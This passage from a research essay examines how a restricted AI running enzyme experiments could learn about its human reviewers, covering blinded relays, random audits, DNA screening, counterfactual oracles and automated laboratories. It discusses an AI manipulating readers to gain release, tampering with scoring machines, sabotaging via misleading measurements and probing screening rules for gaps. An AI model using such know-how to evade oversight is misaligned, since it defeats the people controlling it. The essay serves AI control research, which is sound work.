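The technician's slips and working hours would still leak information to the AI, and so would the biologist's refusals, which happen before the technician sees anything. A technician who doesn't know an experiment's purpose also couldn't point out that the protocol doesn't suit it. The technician would still need to know how dangerous the material was. Blinded clinical trials keep a way to reveal a patient's treatment in an emergency, and a laboratory could similarly keep a sealed description of each tube in case of an accident.

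A relay acts earlier in the process. It turns each of the biologist's decisions into a standard code and sends it at a standard time. The biologist can write freely for colleagues, while the AI sees only "run" or "not run". This removes the wording, the timing and the reviewer's identity, but leaves the decisions themselves, which can carry up to 286 bits a year.

Adding more codes would bring some of the leakage back. The CONSORT guide warns against using one fixed code for every patient in a group, because discovering one patient's treatment can expose everyone's. If a relay sent a "3" whenever a sequence resembled a toxin, the AI could work out what "3" meant from one obvious case and then understand all the others. The relay should also be a program if possible, because a person who summarised the biologist's comments would add habits of their own, which the AI could study instead.

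With a relay in place, the biologist can't explain a refusal or suggest a safer version. The biologist can't easily ask questions either, because "Why did you include this stretch?" reveals which stretch caused concern. The laboratory could ask the AI the same questions about every proposal, but a standard list might well omit the one the biologist needed to ask about variant seventeen.

In the strictest arrangement, reviewers watch and nothing they do reaches the AI. Chalmers asked for this in the 2009 talk that Wood reported. Reviewers could decide whether anybody used the finished enzyme, but they could not stop an individual experiment, because the AI would notice the missing result. They could only shut down the whole project.

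Data monitoring committees play a similar role in medical trials. They review the results as they arrive and can recommend ending the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, notes that blinding these committees is generally discouraged. The members may know which treatment is doing better, while patients and doctors learn only that the trial is continuing.

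An AI that is still running can likewise infer that nobody has yet seen a reason to stop it. If reviewers would shut the project down over one proposal in a thousand, the AI would learn only about 1.4 bits from surviving a thousand proposals. But if they would shut it down over every proposal the biologist now refuses, the project would last about 20 proposals on average. Watching without reacting therefore makes sense only if reviewers can tolerate most of the experiments they dislike. Reviewers who only watched would also be unable to correct the AI as it developed. Martin Budden, commenting on Wood's post, objected that an intelligence that evolved without interacting with people might be too alien for them to deal with.

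After the AI has answered, reviewers can also make the random checks that Armstrong suggested. In an example from the 2017 paper *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, a robot decides which concertgoers are old enough to drink, and a person then checks the ID of a randomly chosen 1% of them. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong calls choosing the sample afterwards "a sort of 'double blindness'". An AI that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently, but people can't reveal which answers will be checked if they haven't chosen them yet.

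Armstrong would ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, since otherwise they couldn't check the answers. A laboratory could meet this condition by having another team remeasure some of the enzymes. If it tested 1% of proposals and every test worked perfectly, it would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten sabotaged proposals. Testing 10% would raise the chance to 65%. The laboratory would have to choose the sample unpredictably and release all results together, or the AI might notice that every tenth result arrived late.

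Such checks measure how trustworthy the AI is, but they don't stop a dangerous experiment that falls outside the sample. The reviewers also reveal information whenever they act on a finding. If they correct the AI about a misleading measurement, it learns what their tests can detect. They could save their findings until the project ended, but the AI might repeat the same mistake for a year. Erasure events use a similar lottery to choose runs that a machine scores and no person sees.

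### DNA screening that keeps secrets from both sides

Companies that make DNA to order usually investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use when an order contains a worrying sequence, according to Gammack in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The SecureDNA system checks the sequence without revealing it to the people running the check. Customers may want to keep their designs secret from competitors, and a leaked list of hazards could help somebody evade the screening.

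Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

1. The DNA maker's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. Several separate computers, called keyservers, transform the disguised pieces with a secret key. Each holds only a share of the key, and in one arrangement any three of five can do the work together.
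3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a scrambled code for each piece, and sends the codes to a database.
4. The database contains known hazards scrambled with the same key. A program looks for identical codes and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

The keyservers' operators learn nothing about the sequence. The database's operators learn how long the order is and may see that it shares pieces with other orders. If there is a match, they also learn which group of scrambled entries it matched. The DNA maker knows the order but doesn't get the list of hazards. A laboratory with permission to use a dangerous sequence can attach a token approved by its biosafety officer. Privacy is limited in this case because ordering that sequence notifies the officer.

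In a restricted AI's laboratory, the AI would be the customer. The reviewers should see everything it orders, so only the secrecy of the list would help. That secrecy is incomplete, because the cryptography protects the list only during the comparison. A customer whose order is denied knows that something in it is on the list, and could map much of the list with enough orders. For publicly known hazards, which made up the entire list in the 2024 version, SecureDNA even shows which pieces of the order matched.

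SecureDNA therefore limits how many pieces anyone can check. Its operators look for unusual patterns of matches and change which variants of a hazard are in the database. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness that could let an attacker get round the limits, and a later version fixed it.

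A restricted AI's laboratory could copy these precautions for hazards on a list. But SecureDNA can scramble its questions because it looks for exact matches between pieces of DNA. The method can't hide a biologist's sense that a protocol is odd, because nobody knows how to write that sense down as a list of things to match.

### Christiano's objection to relying on secrecy

SecureDNA's operators change their secret key regularly, so a stolen key soon becomes useless, but people can't change how they think in the same way. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people from an AI could make it more honest.

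Christiano worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows, because both could score well in training. If the AI knew too little about people to predict their answers, honest answers might be easier for it to learn.

But Christiano, like Kumar and Garrabrant, thought that some information about people would inevitably get through. An AI could combine it into a partial model of its judges. A moderate amount of leakage might be harmless, but the prospect made Christiano uncomfortable. An AI might also learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one. Hiding information could not prevent this, because the training answers alone would show the AI how people see things. A biologist's approvals and refusals are much cruder answers, but they could still teach an AI something about what the biologist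 considers dangerous.

More broadly, Christiano objected to "security through obscurity", a computer-security term for a defence that fails once an attacker learns how it works. Here the defence would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable AI. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people and its own training well, and would reconsider hiding information only if other approaches failed.

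A laboratory can change some of its secrets, much as it would change a key. It can replace its reviewers or change how cautious they are, which makes old knowledge of them less useful. This would protect information about one biologist's habits better than facts that are true of most biologists, such as their tendency to miss rare hazards.

### The gaps left by refused experiments

Even if an intermediary disguises the reviewers perfectly, the year's 50 refusals still show up as missing results. These gaps could also mislead the AI about biology, because the refused enzymes are unlike the rest. If the AI never sees a result for a toxin-like enzyme, it has to guess how such enzymes behave.

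The laboratory could report refusals as equipment failures. Medical researchers sometimes do something similar, and the CONSORT guide lists sham test results among the ways to keep a trial blinded. But patients in such trials have normally agreed to some concealment in advance, and their doctors aren't using the sham results to learn how the disease works. If the laboratory reported an equipment failure for every toxin-like enzyme, the AI might conclude that the toxin-like stretch prevents cells from making the protein. It would then avoid the hazard because of a false belief about biology, and might apply that belief to other designs.

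The lie would also cause trouble for the staff, who would have to keep a second, true set of records. An engineer who saw the false ones might take apart a working machine or ignore a real fault. If the AI noticed that the machine always failed on the same sort of protein, it would learn both what people refuse and that they lie about it.

Intermediaries can avoid lying by reporting both refusals and breakdowns as "no result" and telling the AI beforehand that the code can mean either. But the AI then can't tell which of its protocols failed, so it will repeat some that can't work.

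If breakdowns are rare, most gaps will still be refusals. The laboratory could disguise them by cancelling some approved experiments at random. Let p be the share of proposals the biologist refuses and c the chance that the laboratory cancels an approved one. The share with no result is then m = p + (1 − p)c, and the most that each gap or result can reveal about the biologist's decision, on average, is

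H(m) − (1 − p)H(c)

bits, where H is the binary entropy used earlier. For 1,000 proposals with 5% refused, and no breakdowns, this gives:

| Approved experiments cancelled | Experiments lost | Upper limit on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 286 bits |
| 5% | about 48 | 189 bits |
| 20% | 190 | 109 bits |
| 50% | 475 | 48 bits |

The first few cancellations lower the leakage limit the most. Cancelling 48 experiments cuts the limit by about a third, but the laboratory could cancel half its approved experiments and still leak up to 48 bits.

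The AI could also get around the cancellations by submitting similar proposals. With 20% of approved experiments cancelled, a single missing result has only about a 21% chance of being a refusal. But if the AI submits three nearly identical enzymes and gets no result for any of them, the chance rises to 87%, assuming the biologist would treat all three alike. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to cancel similar proposals together. Whole families of harmless enzymes would then go untested, and one of those enzymes might have been the best at digesting plastic.

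Deleting the AI's old proposals may be a cheaper way to hide the gaps. At the start of each session, the AI would receive a table of completed experiments, with no record of the others it had asked for. It would probably propose some refused enzymes again, but a program could remove those before they reached the biologist. The developers would also have to avoid training the AI on its old proposals. A capable AI might still work out what it would have proposed and notice what was missing from the table. Adding experiments that the AI never asked for would make this harder, but would take laboratory time.

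A laboratory would want to test whether these measures had hidden the reviewers from the AI. Medical researchers sometimes ask patients at the end of a trial to guess which treatment they received, but the CONSORT guide notes that a correct guess may only mean that the patient noticed the treatment working. Similarly, an AI may correctly predict the biologist's refusals from its knowledge of toxicology alone, without having learned anything about the biologist.

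The discussion of Christiano's post includes another kind of test, in which a second program tries to extract facts about people from the AI's internal computations. The test is informative only if the second program doesn't already contain those facts, and nobody can repeat the training in a world where people are different. But a laboratory can change its reviewers, so it could train several small copies of the AI on the same project, half with one biologist and half with another, and see whether a program could identify a copy's reviewer from its internal computations. If so, the blinding had failed to hide the reviewer's identity. Even if the program couldn't identify the reviewer, the copies might still have learned whatever the two biologists had in common.

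## Letting the AI learn only from runs that no person reviewed

An intermediary can hide the reviewers from the AI, but every refused experiment still leaves a gap in the results the AI receives. A laboratory could avoid this by training the AI only on experiments that nobody had a chance to refuse. The idea comes from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which aimed to stop a question-answering AI from manipulating the people who read its answers.

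### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of the answers it could give would lead its readers to release it. If its owners always shut it down without a reward before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing by trying to escape, but it would also gain nothing by answering well.

Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, uses a lottery:

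1. People ask a question, and the AI answers without knowing how the draw will turn out.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. A machine waits for the true outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the AI for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why this setup removes the AI's motive to manipulate people. The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read it, the reward is zero whatever they do, so the AI gains nothing by influencing them.

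The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

E is the erasure event, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity the AI is asked about, such as the percentage of a plastic sample that an enzyme digests in a day. The AI's answer is o, and S is a rule for scoring the answer against the true value.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the AI gets the highest score on average by answering with the expected value of F. A common example is −(F − o)². If F has expected value m and variance v, the average score is

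−v − (m − o)²

The AI can't change v, so its best answer is m. Suppose an enzyme is equally likely to digest 20% or 60% of the plastic. The AI loses 400 points on average if it answers 40, and 800 if it answers 60.

I_E is zero whenever people read the answer, so only erased episodes affect the AI's expected reward. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that an erasure happens. Nobody reads the answer in those episodes, so it can't change F through its readers, and the AI does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Rarer erasures don't change which answer is best, but they give the AI fewer chances to learn.

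### Predictions that change the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a toy problem in which an AI predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction.

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw the AI's prediction, and 7.8 if the AI publicly predicted 6. If the AI publicly predicted 10.5, investors' reactions would lead the company to earn exactly 10.5, so an AI rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5.

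The AI was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not when people read its predictions, because it was still predicting the profits the companies would have made if nobody had read its predictions.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that if a prediction assumes nobody will read it, it describes a situation that no longer holds once someone does. The objection matters only if reading the prediction changes the outcome. An enzyme digests the same amount of plastic whatever the biologist has read, so a counterfactual oracle should suit biochemistry much better than it suits the stock market.

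### The catch in a laboratory

Suppose the enzyme project adopts the lottery. In most episodes, the AI proposes an enzyme and shuts down, and the biologist then decides whether the laboratory should make it. In an erased episode, robots make the enzyme without review, an instrument measures how well it works, and a program scores the AI.

If the developers train the AI only on erased episodes, and keep everything else out of its records, it learns nothing from the biologist's decisions. Refusals also leave no gaps in the erased results. A little information could still leak through the choice of later tasks. For example, if people stopped asking about one plastic, the AI might infer that they had found a good enzyme for it.

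However, the AI would now be learning from physical experiments that nobody had checked. Suppose it makes N proposals, the laboratory erases a share e of them at random, and a share h are hazardous. There are then e × N learning episodes, and the expected number of unreviewed hazardous experiments is e × N × h. For 1,000 proposals, of which 1% are hazardous, this gives:

| Erasure rate | Learning episodes | Expected unreviewed hazards | Chance of at least one |
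|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | about 63% |

Lowering the erasure rate reduces the danger only by reducing what the AI learns. At either rate, the laboratory runs one hazardous experiment without review for every hundred learning episodes. At the lower rate, the AI would have only ten results to learn from after 1,000 proposals.

Bypassing reviewers in this way adds more danger the better they are. Reviewers who stop 90% of hazards would miss one of the ten on average if no proposals were erased. Erasing 1% of proposals raises the expected number of hazardous experiments from 1 to 1.09, and erasing 10% raises it to 1.9. If reviewers stop 99% of hazards, erasing 1% of proposals roughly doubles the expected number, from 0.1 to about 0.2.

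An accident in an erased run might also go unnoticed. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule, people never see an erased answer, so the laboratory would have to destroy the enzyme without finding out what it was. An automatic alarm could halt a dangerous run, but whoever responded would probably need to know what the robots had made. The laboratory would then have to cancel the AI's reward for that run to follow the design.

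Medicine has a similar problem with risk scores. Doctors can use a score to predict which pregnant patients will develop pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and give aspirin to those at high risk. The aspirin prevents some cases, so if statisticians later update the score using data from the same patients, the high-risk ones will look safer than they would have been without treatment.

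One solution is to give no score to a randomly chosen group of patients and use only that group for the update. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that these patients lose the benefit of the score. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (2025), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues calculate that a group of around 10,000 would minimise cases of pre-eclampsia over time. In a 2022 preprint of the paper, they argue that leaving some patients without a score can be the ethical choice, because the alternatives make the score less accurate for everyone.

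This argument is harder to make for unreviewed experiments. The patients without a score would still get the best care doctors could give without it, while no human would review an erased experiment. A mistake could also harm people outside the laboratory who gain nothing from what the AI learns.

### Making the unreviewed runs safer

The problem arises because the AI's answer is itself an experiment. In the original design, the AI only predicted an experiment's result, so people could check the experiment beforehand. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people ask the AI whether a medical treatment will work. The AI has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment when an erasure happens, but they can make sure the test is safe before they ask.

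The biologist could likewise approve an enzyme for testing, and the AI could predict how well it would work. The lottery would decide only whether anyone read the prediction, so the robots would never make an unchecked enzyme. But the AI would no longer be designing enzymes, and it could learn something about the biologist from which enzymes the biologist approved.

Armstrong suggested a way to get advice on choices from such a system in a 2019 post titled *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Suppose people want to know which of many research teams to fund. They commit to funding two randomly chosen teams if an erasure happens, and to comparing the teams' work after a year. They then ask the AI to predict which team would most consistently outperform the others.

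A laboratory could adapt this by asking the AI to predict the performance of every enzyme on a list that reviewers have already cleared. In an erased episode, robots would test ten of the enzymes at random, and the AI's reward would be the sum of its scores on those ten. In other episodes, people could read the predictions and make the most promising enzymes. The AI would still be limited to enzymes that people had thought to list.

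If the laboratory wants the AI to propose its own designs, it could allow erasures only within a class that reviewers consider harmless. For example, the reviewers might clear all 5,700 single changes to a familiar enzyme of 300 amino acids, and a machine could check that each erased proposal belonged to that class. If one in 10,000 of these enzymes were hazardous, 100 erased runs would include 0.01 hazards on average, instead of one.

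But an AI that knew the rule would know it could never earn a reward for a proposal outside the class. It would have no incentive to make those proposals useful or safe, although they are the most likely to be dangerous. The biologist would still review them, but the AI's good behaviour inside the class would be weak evidence about its behaviour outside it.

Drawing the training cases from all proposals avoids this problem. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes Christiano's explanation that, if a learner can't predict which cases will become training data, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the rest. Good behaviour in the training cases is then good evidence of how the learner will behave in the others.

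The laboratory could instead score erased proposals in a computer simulation. Nobody would make anything dangerous, and the AI could learn from far more than 100 episodes. But the AI would learn to design enzymes that score well in the simulation, including any whose scores are too high. The developers could correct the simulation with results from real experiments, but if the biologist had reviewed those experiments, toxin-like enzymes would be missing from the data. The simulation would then probably be least accurate for the enzymes that worry reviewers most.

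### Trusting the scoring machine

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires a scoring machine that the AI can't manipulate. Otherwise, the AI could earn a high reward in an erased episode by tampering with the machine instead of answering well.

Dai at first thought a simple enough machine would rule this out. It would store the AI's answer where it couldn't affect anything, obtain the correct answer independently, and calculate the distance between the two answers. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the machine would still be a physical object in the same world as the AI. Making it hard to hack would be like building a stronger box around a system that was still looking for ways to hurt people.

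Dai later had doubts about the idea. The discussion under the post distinguishes an AI that tries to give accurate answers from one that tries to get a good score from the machine. The two would behave identically until the second found a way to tamper, so developers could not tell them apart by their training results. They would need a way to examine the AI's goal, such as the transparency tools that a STEM AI would also depend on.

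An AI that only predicts results gives the machine just a number, but one that designs enzymes also decides what goes into the measuring instrument. If the instrument detects digested plastic by a change in colour, for example, a brightly coloured protein could get a high score without digesting anything. The biologist might notice the protein's colour in an ordinary run, but nobody would look at an erased run.

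The mathematical argument is also weaker for an AI that designs experiments. It depends on the answer having no effect on F in an erased episode, but a design determines what the robots make, so it affects F even if nobody reads it. The AI would then search for whatever produces the best measurement, and a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that the best measurement comes from the best enzyme.

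Both the prediction and design versions also need an AI that cares only about the current episode. If it cared about later ones, it might try to make its future tasks easier through an answer that people read. Dai lists this among the unsolved problems, because training an AI on single episodes doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current one.

### Erasing answers only in the AI's plans

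Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a version that doesn't need real erasures. The AI learns a model of the real world, then plans with an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen instead of its answer. It finds the answer that would best predict events in that imaginary world and displays it in the real one. People can read every answer, so a laboratory could review every experiment.

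The AI then has to predict what people would do after seeing a blank screen, although its records contain no such cases. Holtman points out that real erasures provide these examples. Without them, the AI might use occasions when people had asked about something else, since an answer to an unrelated question tells them as little as a blank screen.

For a question about an enzyme, the AI could ignore the blank screen and predict the chemistry. But it would have to learn the chemistry from experiments that people had reviewed, so its data would again have gaps where people had refused experiments. For questions that depend on how people react, it would need a model of people. Holtman's design reduces the AI's incentive to manipulate people, but doesn't prevent it from learning about them.

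The same is true of the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which develops the Scientist AI. Developers would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after people used its answers. They could add later observations to the data for a future version, but not feed them back into the current training run.

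Bengio and colleagues prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare at every level of training error and the training doesn't strongly favour them by accident. The predictor wouldn't need unreviewed experiments, but it would learn from a lot of human writing, labelled as claims that people had made. If a laboratory trained a restricted AI in the same way but only on scientific data, each new version could still learn about the reviewers from which experiments were missing.

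## Fully automated laboratories with machine screening

A fully automated laboratory has no biologist whose refusals the AI could study. How well this works depends on how many people a laboratory can do without and how reliably machines detect danger.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

*Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of autonomy for self-driving laboratories, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, an "AI scientist". It places most automation of bioprocesses, which use living cells to make useful products, at levels 1 and 2, where people still supervise closely.

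OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a more ambitious project in February 2026. They used GPT-5 to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell machinery instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it each mixture made. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that contains a great deal of information about people, so the project shows only how far a laboratory can reduce human involvement in experiments.

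The companies' full account is by Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus standards and controls.
2. A validation program checked the layout, volumes, controls and ingredients, and rejected designs that the robots could not run.
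3. Ginkgo's software turned the remaining designs into instructions. Robots in Boston mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. Software sent the measurements to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next plates.

Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project tested about 36,000. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method, which cost $698 a gram. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test.

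### What people still did

The full account lists many human contributions to the project, which Ginkgo Bioworks advertised as having "minimal human involvement". People chose the goal and set the prices used to calculate costs. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol, the validation program and the code connecting GPT-5 to the laboratory. They also made the DNA template, the cell extract, the protein standards and the stock solutions. Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded materials and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely.

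In the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from copies of the same mixture on one plate varied widely, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them, and the typical spread fell to 17%. Halfway through the project, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the best published method. Performance then jumped, but with so many changes at once, we can't tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's designs.

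Two of the 480 plates had basic design faults, which staff discovered only after the robots had run them. On one plate, GPT-5 had tried to override a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. On the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. Staff changed the validation program to prevent the first fault from recurring.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project needed human oversight to improve protocols and handle reagents. Other automated laboratories also rely on people when something breaks. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new materials overnight with nobody present. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work and alerts a graduate student, who can log in from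 bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

An automated version of the enzyme project would probably have a similar staff. It would have no biologist deciding whether each enzyme was safe to make.

### What machines check instead

Ginkgo's validation program checked whether the robots could run a design, not whether the design was dangerous. This check was probably enough for this project, because GPT-5 could only combine listed ingredients to make one familiar protein.

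*AEGIS* (2026) describes a more thorough validator, which checks a robot's instructions for biological mistakes and monitors for physical failures that would not appear in the robot's own log. *AEGIS* calls laboratory robots "biologically blind" because they carry out whatever instructions they receive. If a robot silently fails to add an ingredient, the AI learns from a false measurement and designs the next experiments accordingly.

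A laboratory that makes new proteins also needs DNA screening. If it has its own DNA synthesizer, it has to screen the sequences itself, because no outside supplier will see them.

Hazard classifiers examine more than the genetic sequence. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a program that screens a proposed genetic design before releasing a protocol for it. In a test on the eight designs its rules had been written to handle, the program passed four harmless treatments, refused or flagged three known hazards, and sent one design for further review, so the test doesn't measure its error rate on new designs. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes another such program, which leaves its operator to set the thresholds and doesn't cover what the laboratory does after an approval.

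*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that a separate AI predict the structure of each requested molecule and screen it before a laboratory makes it. Human committees would still review complex protocols in sensitive areas.

Physical containment limits the damage when these checks miss something. In the automated biology laboratories that *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes, robots decontaminate equipment between operations, clean themselves, and handle incompatible biological materials separately. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that automatic safety controls can't cover hazards missing from the model they rely on. Collision controls can keep a robot's arm away from a technician but don't stop the robot from making a toxin, and the paper warns against treating them as a biosecurity policy.

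### How much DNA screening catches

DNA screening is the best measured of these checks. The US standards agency, NIST, sends DNA suppliers a monthly test containing 200 known hazards, 200 harmless sequences and 600 sequences that it does not grade. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that in July 2026 the median supplier flagged 96.75% of the hazards, and so missed six or seven of the 200. Median accuracy across hazards and harmless sequences was 97.88%. A supplier with both median scores would have wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless sequences.

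That detection rate is much higher than people achieved in the studies of peer review and visual search, though the tasks are very different. To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the hazards but needs an overall accuracy of only 75%. A supplier that caught 96% of the hazards could therefore pass while wrongly flagging 45% of the harmless sequences.

False alarms matter more in an automated laboratory because nobody is there to investigate them. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, ten of them hazardous, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless proposals. The laboratory could refuse them all and still lose less work than with that example's cautious reviewers, who refused about 200. At a 45% rate, it would lose nearly 4,500 harmless proposals.

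Results from real orders are harder to interpret than results from a test set. NIST also placed twelve orders for DNA containing viral sequences, which it needed for developing diagnostic tests. Suppliers followed up on nine of them and processed the other three without asking any questions. A supplier may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so those three were not necessarily failures.

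Newly designed proteins are harder to screen. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) found that screening software missed thousands of AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the software flagged 97% of such versions after developers updated it.

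In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools on shorter sequences. Two performed robustly on sequences of only 50 nucleotides (DNA letters). Of the other two, one missed too many hazards and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. All the tools were less reliable on sequences that were less similar to any known hazard. Wittmann and colleagues think today's design tools mostly cannot design working proteins different enough from known hazards to defeat the updated software, but they expect that to change.

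Current screening can therefore rule out known hazards and close variants, but not danger in general, as Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond sequence similarity*. They want new programs that predict what a protein does. Predicting everything a protein might do would be very hard, so each program would only try to confidently rule out one harmful function. The first programs would cover well-understood toxins. Experts would review the sequences a program could not clear. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no screening tool of this kind is ready for routine use.

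DNA screening should catch hazards like variant seventeen, which has a toxin-like stretch. If the AI designed a protein that harmed cells in an entirely new way, the same software would probably miss it. A program that stops 97% of hazards that resemble known ones and none of the rest would stop about 78% overall if one hazard in five were new.

### How people leak in anyway

People write the rules that screening machines apply, so an AI can learn about people from what the machines reject. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues found that screening tools sometimes disagreed about a sequence, partly because their developers had different definitions of a dangerous sequence. An AI that saw enough rejections might work out which definition its laboratory used.

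However, a fixed rule can reveal only a limited amount of information. If the AI knows everything about a screening program except its similarity threshold, which is a whole number from 0 to 100, it can learn at most 6.7 bits from the refusals, no matter how many proposals it makes.

The laboratory could also show the AI its screening rules. From the fourth round, GPT-5 had access to the validation program, so it could have worked out in advance which designs would fail. But an AI attempting sabotage could search such a program for gaps without submitting any suspicious proposals.

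Rules also change, usually because somebody has noticed a problem. After GPT-5 overrode the buffer volume, Ginkgo's staff updated the validation program, so a design that had once passed would now fail. A restricted AI could infer from such a change both that people had looked at its work and what they had objected to.

A classifier trained on human judgements contains more information about people than a threshold does. Suppose the developers train one on the biologist's 1,000 decisions from the first year, then remove the biologist. Those decisions carry at most 286 bits, so if nothing else about the biologist went into the classifier, the AI can't extract more than that about the biologist from it, even with a million proposals. A biologist who stayed on could reveal up to 286 bits every year. But the AI could test the classifier thousands of times a day, so it might approach the limit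 quickly. Every retraining on new decisions would also raise the limit.

The goal given to an AI can also leak information. GPT-5 had to minimise cost in dollars per gram, using the retail prices of ingredients, which reflect what people want and how hard it is to supply. A laboratory could avoid this by asking a restricted AI for the most protein instead of the cheapest, though the best mixture might then be too expensive to use.

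In the last round, the companies also graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by experts, and used the grades to choose which designs to run. A restricted AI that saw which of its designs had run could learn what those experts considered good reasoning. In the first three rounds, a second AI, acting as a senior scientist, graded the designs. In the fourth and fifth, the companies chose at random among the valid designs, and costs still fell. A laboratory may therefore be able to choose designs without judging the AI's reasoning, although the improvements to the DNA and cell extract make these rounds hard to compare.

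Measurements often come with details about the laboratory. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received reagent lot numbers, records of liquid-handling errors and the actual incubation times. Incubation sometimes took up to 30 hours instead of 20 when the laboratory was busy, so the times carried information about other people's work. But GPT-5 also needed them to interpret its results, since a mixture left for ten extra hours may make more protein. Instead of reporting the times, a laboratory could discard any run that went over.

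GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, and staff bought those that were commercially available. If a restricted AI submitted a list of 20 ingredients, a yes or no to each would give it at most 20 bits of information, some of it about what suppliers stock. The AI could also use its reasons for wanting each ingredient to influence the people who read them.

Laboratory equipment can reveal how people work, because many commercial machines imitate how a scientist would do the job by hand. Helleckes and colleagues describe a future laboratory in which cameras maintain a live model of the room and an AI instructs both robots and people. A restricted AI in that role would learn a lot about the people it instructed. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that people have already disclosed personal information to the chat interfaces of automated laboratories. A restricted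 AI's laboratory would need to keep staff conversations entirely separate from experimental records.

Finally, technicians have to repair faults. If a machine always restarts at nine in the morning, the AI can infer when somebody arrives for work. If certain mixtures clog the dispensers, the AI could also use them to cause faults deliberately and see how long people take to respond. Releasing every result at a fixed hour would hide the repair times, but hiding that the clogged runs had failed would be harder.

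### What the machines cannot judge

A biologist can notice a danger that no rule covers, but developers can add a new hazard to a screening program only after somebody has recognised it. GovAI's stop conditions could halt a run that produced a surprising result, but somebody would then have to review the result.

Machine screening is also poor at assessing the purpose of an order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that DNA suppliers check their customers because the risk depends partly on who wants a sequence and why. In an automated laboratory, every order comes from the same AI, and confirming that the laboratory is a legitimate customer doesn't show why the AI ordered a particular variant.

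Misleading experiments are a particular problem because an AI that measured its enzymes in a way that made poor ones look good could pass every check described above. The robots could run the protocol, and the DNA would be harmless. In the interview *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty used a biologists' saying, "you get what you screen for", to explain why a mixture tuned for one protein might not suit others. The saying also applies to an AI that earns its reward from a badly chosen measurement.

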